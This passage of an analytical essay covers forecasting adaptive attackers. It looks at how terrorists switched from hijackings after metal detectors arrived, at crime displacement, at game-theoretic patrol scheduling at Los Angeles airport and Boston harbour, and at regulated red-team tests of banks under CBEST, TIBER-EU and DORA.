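hₜ and kₜ are the numbers of hijackings and kidnappings in quarter t, and Dₜ is 0 before the detectors arrive and 1 afterwards. The detectors' immediate effects are c₁ and c₂, and the b terms carry those effects into later quarters. For example, if b₁₁ is 0.5, b₁₂ is 0 and c₁ is −3, the detectors prevent 3 hijackings in the first quarter, 4.5 in the second and eventually 3 / (1 − 0.5), or 6, in every quarter.

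Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell and kidnappings rose from the same date, which is what switching would produce. A general rise or fall in terrorism would tend to move both in the same direction.

However, something else could have changed at about that time. If a new group that preferred kidnapping had become active in early 1973, the estimated effect of the metal detectors would include its attacks. The fall in incidents involving diplomats is a reason for caution, because airport metal detectors don't protect embassies. Enders and Sandler allowed for some types of attack being complements, which rise and fall together, perhaps because the same groups use both. But an unrelated change in 1973 could also explain the fall.

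The data also included only 20 quarters before the detectors arrived, which covered the worst years for hijackings. Governments tend to act after a surge, when numbers may be about to fall anyway. Finally, the study counted attacks and did not track individual attackers, so it could not show that anyone who would have hijacked a plane kidnapped somebody instead.

### Most American hijackers were not terrorists

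Dugan and colleagues separated the hijackers by motive. They studied 826 hijackings around the world between 1947 and 1985 and estimated how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. Their coefficients for the measures of early 1973 imply these changes:

| Type of hijacking | Change in the rate of attempts |
|---|---|
| From US airports | −80% |
| From airports elsewhere | −48% |
| By people who were not terrorists | −63% |
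| By terrorists | −47%, not statistically significant |

They concluded that the policies had deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. If so, there would be little switching to explain, because terrorists who kept hijacking planes at the old rate would not have needed to replace hijackings with other attacks.

Their data support a weaker conclusion. With only 123 terrorist hijackings, the estimate is consistent with anything from a 77% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers could also easily have arisen by chance, as the paper acknowledged, so screening may have deterred terrorists almost as much as everyone else.

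The study does show that terrorists switching to other attacks can't explain most of the sharp fall in hijackings at US airports. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States. Most of the people stopped by screening there wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and those who wanted to reach Cuba had no reason to assassinate a diplomat instead. Terrorists who switched would mostly have been responding to security at foreign airports. Those airports introduced detectors gradually, so January 1973 is only a rough date for the change these terrorists faced.

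Part of the drop in hijackings may reflect fewer copycats. Dugan and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Holden, which found that each successful hijacking for transport in the United States led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful extortion led to two. If screening stops a hijacking that would have inspired a copycat, it also prevents the copycat's attempt, and the would-be copycat has no planned hijacking to replace with another kind of attack.

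The drop in hijackings also can't be credited to the detectors alone. Two days before police had to be at the checkpoints, the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Dugan and colleagues could not separate the effects of the detectors, the police and the agreement. An order for tighter screening in January 1972 had not reduced hijackings from US airports, perhaps because it was less visible to the public. The drop did not last, and there were 20 hijackings from US airports in 1980 and 21 in 1983.

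*The Challenge of Terrorism* (Sandler, Arce and Enders, 2008), co-written by two economists from the earlier work, repeats that work's findings on metal detectors and embassies. It adds that tighter security in rich countries could move attacks to less protected places abroad. It also acknowledges how hard it is to know how many attacks would have happened without a given policy.

### What happens when ordinary crime gets harder

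Criminologists call switching "displacement" and have far more cases to study. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in a particular setting, such as better locks or lighting. Displacement appeared in 26% of the 574 observations that could have revealed it.

In another 27%, the opposite happened and crime also fell somewhere the measure did not cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A thief who knows that a car park has new cameras, but not how far they reach, may avoid the next street as well.

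The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that the results are only a general guide. One observation might involve a handful of burglaries and another several hundred. Evaluators can also miss displacement if they look in the wrong place. For example, a burglar who takes up online fraud will not appear in the next neighbourhood's burglary figures.

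Even when crime moves, the increase elsewhere is usually smaller than the reduction, according to the Center's guide for police. If new locks prevent 100 burglaries on one estate and cause 30 on the next, some crime is displaced, but the total still falls by 70.

*Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* reached a similar conclusion about the New Deal for Communities, a programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods in England. It found virtually no displacement to surrounding areas and fairly widespread benefits there. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) concluded that offenders giving up and benefits spreading often outweigh displacement. It noted that much crime happens where opportunities are easy, such as in an industrial area deserted at night. Many people who commit crimes there will not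 look for another target once someone puts up a fence.

These results are a good reason to doubt that switching is automatic, but they don't show how often terrorists switch. A teenager who steals from an unlocked warehouse may not have been planning to steal anything that evening, but a group trying to free its imprisoned members still has that goal after the airport installs a metal detector.

### Who switches and who gives up

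Dugan and colleagues used a simple model of the decision. A hijacking is worth attempting if

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the chance of success as the hijacker sees it, and the cost is what the hijacker suffers on failure. They estimated that the actual chance of success for a typical flight from a US airport fell from 30% to 5% after the measures of 1973. At 30%, the benefit has to be more than 2.3 times the cost. At 5%, it has to be more than 19 times the cost.

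The consequences of failure were already becoming more severe. Landes found that the hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 received almost 30 years on average. From the third quarter of 1971, 7 of 68 hijackers were killed during the attempt.

The same model can show who would switch. Suppose a terrorist group values a successful hijacking at 10 and a failed one at −3. With a 30% chance of success, a hijacking is worth (0.3 × 10) − (0.7 × 3), or 0.9. The group values the outcomes of a kidnapping the same way but has only a 25% chance of success, so a kidnapping is worth 0.25 and the group prefers hijacking. If the chance of a successful hijacking falls to 5%, a hijacking is worth −2.35, and the group switches to kidnapping.

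A small change in any of three things would make the group give up instead:

- **Motivation:** Somebody who only wants to reach Cuba gains nothing from a kidnapping, so its value is −2.25. Hijackers with that aim stay at home unless they can find another way to travel.
- **Skill:** If the group is less experienced and has only a 20% chance of carrying out a kidnapping, its value is −0.4.
- **The next-best option:** If the group values a successful kidnapping at 8 instead of 10, because it attracts less publicity, its value is −0.25.

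Kidnappings and barricade missions were close substitutes for hijackings because all three gave terrorists hostages to bargain with. Two AI models can be much closer substitutes, since a person refused by one can open the other in the same browser.

The model is less reliable for attackers who do not mind being caught or killed. Dugan and colleagues used the US aviation authority's definition of success, which requires hijackers to reach their destination without immediate arrest or death. By that definition, the hijackings of September 11, 2001 failed. A hijacker's imprisonment or death may also matter little to a group that can recruit someone else, even if it matters a lot to the hijacker.

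### Partial switching and old records

Some attackers probably switch methods, especially organised groups with a lasting aim and a similar method available, but many others give up. An attacker-defender model that assumes everyone switches is therefore useful as a worst case for a determined group, but it overestimates how much harm moves elsewhere when most offenders are opportunists.

A defence can still reduce total harm when some attackers switch to another kind of attack. Suppose terrorists carry out 10 hijackings and 5 kidnappings a year. Metal detectors then prevent 8 of the hijackings, but 2 of those 8 are replaced by kidnappings. That leaves 2 hijackings and 7 kidnappings, or 9 attacks instead of 15. A kidnapping would have to do four times as much harm as a hijacking to cancel out the benefit.

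But a planner who still uses the old record will expect twice as many hijackings as kidnappings, when kidnappings now outnumber hijackings by more than three to one. Some of this error would remain even if all 8 attackers had given up instead of switching, because there would then be 2 hijackings and 5 kidnappings. The planner could correct the hijacking figure by estimating how well the detectors work. Correcting the kidnapping figure is harder, because that figure depends on what the 8 attackers wanted and what else they could do.

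## Airport and harbour patrols: forecasting an attacker who watches the defence

A would-be hijacker can plan around a metal detector because it stays in one place, but police officers, dogs and patrol boats can move unpredictably. From 2007, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California supplied security agencies with programs that pick patrol locations at random but favour the most important targets. Some of these programs also forecast which target an attacker will choose. They help to show whether probabilities can be useful against an adversary if those probabilities come from a model of the adversary's choice.

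### One guard and two targets

Suppose a successful attack does 10 units of damage at an airport's terminal and 4 at its car park. The airport has one guard, who stops any attack at the guarded site. If the attacker picks a target by tossing a coin, the guard should always stand at the terminal. Half the attacks then hit the car park, and the expected damage is 2.

An attacker who watches the airport for a week will notice that the guard never leaves the terminal, and will attack the car park, causing a loss of 4. Always guarding the car park would be worse, because the attacker would hit the terminal and cause a loss of 10. So the lowest loss the airport can guarantee with a fixed guard is 4.

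The airport can do better by choosing the guard's position at random each day. If the guard is at the terminal with probability p, an attack there does 10(1 − p) damage on average and an attack on the car park does 4p. The two are equal, at 2.86, when p is 10/14, or about 71%. Even an attacker who knows this probability can't do more damage than that on average, so the airport could publish it, whereas Brown and Cox's experts had to keep their ranking of attacks secret.

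The airport still has to hide where the guard is today. An attacker who can see the guard before choosing will always hit the unguarded target, which raises the expected loss to (0.71 × 4) + (0.29 × 10), or 5.71. That is worse than leaving the guard at the terminal every day.

Randomising also costs something if the attacker isn't watching. Against the coin-tosser, the 71% schedule loses 2.86 instead of 2.

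### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport did not have enough police to check every road and terminal at once. Its police had been setting up one vehicle checkpoint a day in a fixed sequence that eventually repeated. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a program from Tambe's group, to decide when and where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. In November they also began using it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to the terminals.

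*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) describes the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. In the attacker-defender models of power grids, the attacker sees exactly what the defender has protected. In ARMOR's model, the attacker knows how often each road has a checkpoint, but not which roads will have one on a given day.

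The police and the researchers assigned two values to each combination of checkpoint and attack, one for the police and one for the attacker. The values depended on how much damage an attacker could do on that road and on the officers' chance of catching the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. One side's gain did not have to equal the other's loss, since a terrorist might gain publicity even from being caught. The police also distinguished several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-funded groups, and estimated how common each type was.

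ARMOR then calculated the best probability for each combination of checkpoints and drew a schedule at random using those probabilities. For example, with two checkpoints to place on three roads, two of which are important, it might choose the two important roads 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers could change the schedule if they had specific intelligence, but the program warned them if their changes were likely to make the probabilities worse.

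Tambe's group compared these schedules with ones that chose every option with equal probability. On one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37 points for the police, while six teams assigned with equal probability scored −1.47. But the researchers calculated both scores with the same values and attackers they had used to design the ARMOR schedule, so the comparison shows that the weighting matters if those assumptions are right.

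They also tested a version with two types of attacker, and the best odds hardly changed as the share of one type went from 10% to 90%. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, reported that making every successful attack four times as bad for the police left the schedules for one and three checkpoints unchanged. This is encouraging, because nobody knew the true figures. However, they warned that other changes to the values could alter the schedule a great deal.

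Evidence from the airport itself is harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers at the checkpoints found guns in seven vehicles, including one that held 22 weapons, and made five arrests. But the police had also used a larger budget to run several checkpoints at once and had started moving them during the day. Nobody knows how many guns officers would have found using the old sequence with the same number of checkpoints, or how many of the people carrying guns meant to attack the airport. Taylor and colleagues also pointed out that measuring deterrence would require counting the attacks that didn't happen.

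### Attackers who make mistakes

Like the grid models, ARMOR assumed that each attacker would pick the best available target. Real people misjudge odds, act on hunches or stick to a plan they like. "Quantal response", a model from behavioural economics, allows for such mistakes by making better targets more likely choices but not certain ones. If uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, the probability of choosing it is

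qᵢ = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the targets, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter λ measures how strongly the attacker responds to payoffs. When λ is 0, every target is equally likely, as with the coin-tosser. A random hazard such as a storm may strike some places more often than others, but the guard doesn't affect where it strikes either. When λ is very large, the attacker almost always picks the best target.

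At the airport, suppose the attacker's payoff is the airport's expected loss. If the guard is always at the terminal, the payoffs are 0 for the terminal and 4 for the car park. With λ at 0.25, the attacker is exp(1), or 2.7, times as likely to choose the car park. The expected losses for different values of λ are:

| λ | Always guard the terminal | Guard it 71% of the time | Best share of time at the terminal | Loss with that share |
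|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.86 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 84% | 2.67 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 2.86 | 75% | 2.81 |
| Very large | 4.00 | 2.86 | 71% | 2.86 |

The minimax schedule of 71% loses the same amount against every attacker. A defender who knows λ can do better, but in this example only slightly unless the attacker is careless. An airport that chooses 84% because it thinks λ is 0.25 loses 0.19 less than with minimax if it is right. But if the attacker is a perfect optimiser, the car park is too exposed and the airport loses 3.36, which is 0.50 more than with minimax. If those are the only two possibilities, the airport should choose 84% only if it is at least 73% sure that the attacker is careless.

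### Coast Guard patrols in Boston

The US Coast Guard began using quantal response in the port of Boston in April 2011, in a program called PROTECT. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, called it the first real-world security use of the model that they knew of. The program set when each patrol would start, which of nine areas the boat would visit and what the crew would do there. A risk analysis firm estimated the value of each target from the deaths, injuries and economic damage an attack might cause. As in Los Angeles, the program was designed for an attacker who had watched long enough to learn the odds of each patrol and would then attack a single target.

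The Coast Guard had no record of attacks from which to estimate λ. Its experts ruled out both a purely random attacker and a perfect one, and the researchers settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. They chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range, but acknowledged that choosing λ was still difficult.

In simulations, the schedule based on λ = 1.5 did better than minimax across the whole range of λ. The simulated attackers all followed the quantal response formula, so the result shows that the schedule can tolerate a wrong value of λ, but not that real attackers follow the formula.

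Boat crews sometimes have to leave a patrol for other work, so in another simulation the researchers let the protection of each target vary by up to 10 or 20 percentage points from the plan. The quantal response schedule then beat minimax for every λ they tried. Minimax tends to leave several targets equally attractive to the attacker, so a drop in protection at any one of them makes it more attractive than the planner intended.

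The airport has the same problem. Suppose its guard is equally likely to be at the terminal 10 percentage points more or less often than planned, and a perfectly optimising attacker notices which. The average loss rises to 3.56 under the 71% schedule and stays at 3.36 under the 84% schedule. A planner who expected these deviations could aim for 81% and reduce the average loss to 3.26, without assuming that the attacker makes mistakes.

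The Coast Guard also compared its patrols before and after the change. Previously, boats went out much more on one day of the week than on another, and crews sometimes visited valuable targets less often than minor ones. Both patterns largely disappeared. A team of mock attackers, who assessed the port as people linked to al-Qaeda might, thought the new patrols were a stronger deterrent. Crews also reported more illegal activity, with no extra boats or staff. But the mock attackers had given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, which could account for some of the improvement.

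The schedules puzzled some users. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was broken. If each of the 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two hours will go unused on average. A planner who filled these gaps by hand would make the next patrol easier to predict.

The Coast Guard considered the Boston trial a success. New York adopted the system in early 2012, and the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were next, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

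### Testing the forecasts on people

Real attacks are too rare to show which model of an attacker is best, so Tambe's group tested several on volunteers. For *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) recruited players online for a game with eight gates and three guards. Players saw the chance that each gate was guarded, the points they would win for opening it unguarded and the points they would lose if caught. They then chose a gate and earned or lost a cent for each point.

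The researchers tried ten defences on each of seven sets of rewards and penalties, with at least 80 people playing each combination. About two-thirds of the time, players chose a gate that did not have the highest expected payoff. On average, defences based on quantal response beat minimax in all seven sets, and the differences were statistically significant. Minimax generally had the better worst case, as it is designed to.

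Some of the other defences failed because they gave little protection to gates that seemed unattractive to attackers. One gate had a reward of only 1 for players and a penalty of 10. Two of the methods guarded it no more than 5% of the time, yet about 10% of players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points each time one succeeded. The designers had in effect filtered out an attack because it would be a poor choice for the attacker.

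Quantal response did less well against a newer method called MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistakes instead of trying to predict them. For example, if an attacker gives up 2 points by choosing a worse target, MATCH might allow the defender's result to be at most 2 points worse than if the attacker had chosen well. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, summarised an earlier experiment with over 100 sets of payoffs, in which MATCH did significantly better. The experimenters then took 15 sets in which MATCH had won clearly and used a large amount of data from players to re-estimate λ for each, but MATCH still did better.

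The second round favoured MATCH because it used sets on which MATCH had already won. Even so, the result is a serious problem for quantal response, which had the advantage of data that no port or airport has about terrorists. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that people don't judge targets by expected payoff at all, in which case no value of λ would make the formula accurate.

Both experiments used volunteers playing for small sums, as Yang and colleagues recognised. A group that spends months preparing one attack may make fewer mistakes than someone choosing gates online for half an hour. If so, quantal response would probably have a smaller advantage over minimax.

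### Attack probabilities as an output

Quantal response treats the attacker's aims as known and the attacker's choice as error-prone. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a method that combines risk analysis with game theory. This method usually assumes that the attacker picks the best option, but that the defender is unsure what the attacker wants and believes. The analyst can imagine many possible attackers with different aims and beliefs, and take the share who would choose a given attack as its probability.

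Suppose the airport thinks there is a 60% chance that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and a 40% chance that the attacker has a grudge against a company that keeps its vans in the car park and will attack there whatever the guard does. Both kinds of attacker know how often the guard is at each place.

| Guard's share of time at the terminal | Chance that the attacker chooses the terminal | Expected loss |
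|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 3.36 |
| 70% | 60% | 2.92 |
| 80% | 0% | 3.20 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 |

When the terminal is guarded more than 71% of the time, the attacker who wants to do the most damage switches to the car park. A planner who asked experts for the probability of each attack, as in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, might be given 60% for the terminal and treat that figure as fixed. The planner would then calculate that guarding the terminal all the time reduces the expected loss to 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, but the actual loss would be 4 because the attacker would choose the car park.

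A real analysis would include a wide range of possible aims, so the probability would change gradually instead of dropping to zero at 71%. The analyst can repeat the calculation for any defence, including one that nobody has built yet.

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, applied the method to air marshals, the undercover officers who travel on passenger flights. In their example, a hijacking has a 10% chance of success with marshals on board and an 80% chance without. With marshals, the government scores the outcome as 80 if no hijacking succeeds and 0 if one does. Without them, the scores are 100 if no hijacking succeeds and 10 if one does. If π is the probability that someone attempts a hijacking, the expected score is 80 − 8π with marshals and 100 − 72π without. Marshals are worthwhile if π is above about 31%.

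To estimate π, the analyst has to consider how the hijackers see their chances. The hijackers can't tell whether marshals are on board, so they must guess what the government has decided. Their guess depends on what they think the government expects them to do, which depends on what they think the government believes about them, and so on. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that both sides share the same knowledge of each other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua considered that unrealistic because terrorists hide their aims and beliefs. They recommended following the regress for as many steps as the intelligence supports, then using a deliberately vague probability and checking whether the decision depends on it.

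In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Jason Merrick and Gregory Parnell compared adversarial risk analysis with event trees, decision trees, game theory and other methods by applying them all to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating the probability of each attack directly is a complex judgement, especially because the expert has to allow for the attacker's response to the screening. Adversarial risk analysis and similar methods break that judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts when the defence changes. Because the screening problem was an illustration, the comparison could show what each method requires of experts but not which would best predict a real smuggler's behaviour.

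### How well can a defender know an attacker's aims?

Adversarial risk analysis is the best reply to the claim that probability fails against adversaries. Brown and Cox's examples show that probabilities fail when they stay fixed while the attacker learns or adapts, but an analyst who models the attacker's choice can account for learning and adaptation. The criticism of ranking by likelihood is therefore too broad if it covers every use of probability.

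One obvious objection is that modelling the attacker replaces a difficult question, how likely an attack on the terminal is, with several others about what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and how the attacker weighs risks. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, reviewed the evidence on how terrorists make decisions and found some support for modelling them. Terrorists tend to use riskier tactics only when these are more effective, and they have quickly changed targets when security tightened. But they don't always choose the targets that best serve their stated goals, and their beliefs may be badly distorted. A group may also value an attack for what it means to its members, which an outsider could easily miss.

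Smaller questions are still easier to investigate. An intelligence officer may have evidence about a group's grievances or its knowledge of an airport, but is unlikely to have direct evidence for or against a probability such as 60%. Colleagues can also challenge an assumption about a grievance more easily than a probability stated without reasons.

The defender does not always need precise answers either. In the airport example, minimax remains the best schedule unless the chance of a grudge is above 71%. Above that, the guard should always be at the car park. An analyst who can say only that the chance is between 20% and 60% therefore has enough information to choose. If the range were 50% to 90%, the best schedule would depend on the attacker's aims, and the analyst would not know them well enough to choose. The airport could then use the 71% schedule, which keeps the expected loss to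 2.86 whatever the attacker wants.

Learning an attacker's habits from past attacks creates another risk. Nguyen and Yadav (2022) pointed out in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* that a clever attacker can change behaviour to mislead the defender. At the airport, a thief could make a series of careless-looking attempts until the police decide that λ is 0.25 and move to the 84% schedule. The thief could then concentrate on the car park, where the airport's average loss per attempt would have risen from 2.86 to 3.36. This tactic would suit a smuggler or thief who expects to make many attempts, but not a group planning a single attack.

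Defenders seldom have enough terrorist attacks to learn from. Tambe (2012) named this shortage of data as one of two main obstacles to evaluating security systems, the other being that adversaries won't cooperate in the evaluation. The airport and the port could check whether their patrols had become less predictable, but not whether their predictions about the attacker were correct.

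## Simulated attacks on banks: red teams as reverse stress tests

A bank can learn more about how hackers would attack it than an airport can learn about terrorists, because it can pay skilled people to break into its systems and see how they get in. The supervisors who ask banks to devise plausible ways of losing capital also order these tests.

The Bank of England and the UK's other financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. A bank hires one company to study who might attack it and another to simulate an attack. Only a small group of managers knows about the test, so the security staff should respond as they would to real intruders. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 10 weeks of intelligence work and 14 weeks for the attack phase, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST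 Implementation Guide*.

TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming) is a similar set of methods that authorities in the EU can choose to adopt. A TIBER-EU test covers the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework*, 2025), whereas an ordinary penetration test often looks for technical weaknesses in a single system.

Such tests became a legal requirement for many large financial firms in January 2025, when the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025), covered firms must test at least every three years, and the ECB is responsible for the tests of the largest banks. Banks can follow TIBER-EU to meet the requirement, but the ECB (2025) notes that DORA and its technical standards take precedence.

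### The steps of a DORA test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the technical standards. A test goes roughly as follows:

1. The bank chooses critical functions to test, such as processing payments. It considers how much the rest of the financial system depends on each function and whether another firm could take over. It also sets "flags", the objectives that the testers will try to reach in the systems behind those functions. One flag might be the ability to alter payment records.
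2. An outside company gathers intelligence on the bank's weaknesses and likely attackers, which typically takes about four weeks. It proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods, and the manager in charge of the test selects at least three.
3. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which the bank and the authority approve. Under TIBER-EU, the bank and the intelligence company also check that the flags still make sense.
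4. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and reports its progress every week to the few people who know about the test.
5. The bank tells its security staff what happened. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, they and the red team replay it together and look at weaknesses that the red team had no chance to test.
6. The bank gives the authority a plan for repairs, which includes the root cause of each weakness and names the people responsible for fixing it.

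The regulation's articles on closing a test and making repairs do not require the red team to try again. The replay helps the security staff understand the attack, but the bank may not have finished its repairs by then. The next compulsory test could be three years away, so a bank that wants to know whether it has closed a route should arrange a retest itself.

CBEST has a similar gap. The regulators track a bank's repairs, often for 6 to 12 months, and the Bank of England expects formal confirmation when the bank completes them. A fix can be recorded as complete and still fail, for instance because the bank changed a password on one server but forgot to change it on the backup.

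### A defined failure and a search for a route

Like a reverse stress test, a red-team test starts with a failure and looks for a way to cause it. The main difference is in how the search works:

| | Reverse stress test of capital | Red-team test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure fixed in advance | A given loss of capital | A flag, such as control of payment records |
| Where the search takes place | A model of the bank and the economy | The bank's live systems, staff and procedures |
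| Aim of the search | The likeliest scenario, or one the bank considers relevant | A route that works |
| Result | A scenario, sometimes with an estimated probability | A route, or a record of how far the testers got |

Suppose a bank's past incidents suggest that attackers are most likely to get in by deceiving an employee. The bank has trained its employees well, and the red team's first attempts to deceive them fail. The red team then finds a user account that the bank created for a supplier and forgot to close, and uses it to reach the payment system. Forgotten supplier accounts might come fifth in a ranking of past incidents, but the red team can use one without knowing how often anyone has done so before.

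The attacker-defender models of power grids also ignore likelihood. They find the worst attack within the attacker's means, but only among those the modeller has included. A red team usually settles for a route that works, even if another would be easier or more damaging. However, it can find the forgotten account, which nobody would have put in a model.

### Intelligence about known attackers

Likelihood still affects which attackers the intelligence company chooses for the red team to imitate. When the Bank of England launched CBEST, its executive Andrew Gracie said the tests would simulate the attacks with the most potential to harm financial stability, "combining probability and impact", as Private Banker International reported. The current CBEST guide tells intelligence companies to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible".

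Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the intelligence company ranks possible attackers by intent and capability, explains why it has excluded others, and writes at least three scenarios for the attackers with the highest threat scores. One scenario must include an interruption of service, one tampering with data, and one a leak of confidential information.

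This ranking can go wrong in the same way as a ranking of burglaries. In an invented example from the ECB's guidance, a group working for a hostile government had attacked only targets outside finance until it disabled a neighbouring country's payment processor for two weeks. A bank that chose its scenarios a month before that attack, based on the group's past targets, might have left the group out. An analyst who considered the group's abilities and the changing relations between the countries would have been more likely to include it.

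Ranking attackers poorly does less damage here than ranking routes poorly would, because the scenario gives the red team an attacker to imitate and a goal but leaves the testers to find their own way through the bank's systems. The ECB tells them to be ready to switch methods. If two groups of attackers would both exploit the same forgotten account, a test that imitates either group may reveal it.

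The rules also leave some room for attacks that nobody has seen. The European Commission's regulation allows at most one of the selected scenarios to involve a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". A test with the minimum of three scenarios must therefore include at least two that reflect known threats. TIBER-EU has an optional "scenario X", which appears to serve the same purpose.

There are good reasons to limit invented threats. Tests are expensive, and the intelligence company could invent attacks indefinitely. A bank's board is also more likely to pay for repairs if the attack resembles one that has happened elsewhere. But a bank can include only one forward-looking scenario however many it runs, which seems too strict when attackers' methods are changing quickly. A bank worried about a new kind of attack could test it outside the official scheme.

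### Scope, time and the law

A red team works under a deadline and a contract, unlike real attackers, who can spend months preparing and can break the law. Under the EU regulation, testers must not deliberately interrupt critical functions, destroy equipment without permission or attack systems outside the agreed scope. CBEST may leave out physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a bank's systems with traffic. In some cases testers can reach a point from which they could do serious damage, then stop there.

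Both schemes partly make up for these limits by helping the attackers. In CBEST, the bank gives the intelligence company an overview of the systems in scope, which an outsider might take months to piece together. If the red team gets stuck, the managers running the test can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account inside the bank's network, so it has time to test the later stages.

A leg-up changes what the result means. Suppose a red team fails to get in for eight weeks, receives an ordinary employee's account, and takes control of the payment system two weeks later. The test has shown that a dishonest employee could do the same, as could an outsider who obtained such an account, but not that an outsider could obtain one. Telling the board only that the red team took control of the payment system in ten weeks would overstate what an outsider could do and understate what an employee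 could do.

The choice of scope can also hide problems, because a manager who wants a good result could leave out the oldest and weakest system. The Bank of England tells testing companies to report any bank they suspect of manipulating the scope or warning its security staff. It also asks testers what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. Their answer is only an opinion, but they have just spent weeks inside the bank's systems.

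### What the 2025 tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (last updated January 20, 2026) combines results from 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Testers mostly imitated highly capable government-backed groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or an insider.

Many of the weaknesses the red teams exploited were basic. Some firms had not installed security updates or configured their systems consistently. Others had weak passwords, or employees who kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some gave accounts more access than they needed, failed to separate critical systems from the rest of the network, or had helpdesks that did not properly check who was calling. Several kinds of monitoring also missed intruders.

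The testers recorded 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. These were individual steps, such as gaining a foothold or moving from one system to another, so the total doesn't mean that the red teams reached 469 flags. We also can't calculate a success rate from it without the number of failed attempts.

These findings suggest that the choice of attacker may matter less than it seems. A firm that keeps passwords in a shared folder is vulnerable both to a foreign intelligence service and to much less skilled intruders. Real criminals exploit some of the same weaknesses. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the findings, gave the example of Scattered Spider, a group that has persuaded helpdesk staff to reset passwords.

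However, testers with a deadline have little reason to try something difficult when something easy works. Basic weaknesses were often enough for the red teams to succeed, so they may never have needed the harder routes, and the results don't show that a firm would be safe after fixing those weaknesses. The 13 firms were also not a random sample, since regulators choose participants partly for their importance to the financial system.

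### What a red team can prove

A successful test proves that a route existed at the time from the testers' starting position. This is strong evidence because it does not depend on a model or an expert's estimate.

A test can't prove that there is no other route. Suppose a bank has ten routes to its payment system and a red team has a 20% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that a test finds none is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At a second bank with only one route, the chance is 80%. A test that finds nothing is therefore more than seven times as likely at the second bank. Such a result is good evidence that a bank has few routes, but both banks have at least one.

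A successful test can also create false confidence. At the first bank, the red team will find two of the ten routes on average. If the bank closes only those two, an attacker with the same skill and time still has an 83% chance of finding at least one of the other eight. But if seven of the ten depend on the same careless handling of passwords, fixing that problem would leave three routes and reduce the attacker's chance to 49%. This is why the EU regulation's requirement to look for root causes is important.

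Repeating the test helps if the new testers search differently from the old ones. At the bank with one route, a single team would miss it 80% of the time, while five independent teams would all miss it about a third of the time. Five teams with identical habits might do no better than one. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between assessments, and regulators will question firms that don't.

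A red team also does not show how often real attackers will try a route, since the testers attacked only because the bank paid them. The bank has to get that information from other sources, such as records of attempted intrusions or intelligence about particular groups.

The National Academies committee that reviewed the US bioterrorism assessment saw red teams as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they had overlooked about their opponents. But it warned that red teaming "only reveals vulnerabilities" and doesn't directly help officials choose between kinds of defence. After the attack through the supplier's account, for example, the bank could check its suppliers more often, improve its monitoring or buy better backups. Checking suppliers would be the most direct response, but better monitoring might also catch intruders who come in another way.

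### The ECB's 2024 test of recovery

In its 2024 cyber resilience stress test, the ECB assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that a cyberattack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. This avoided the question of how attackers would get in. The ECB (2024) asked 109 banks how they would respond and recover. All of them filled in a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery of their IT systems, and supervisors visited them to check.

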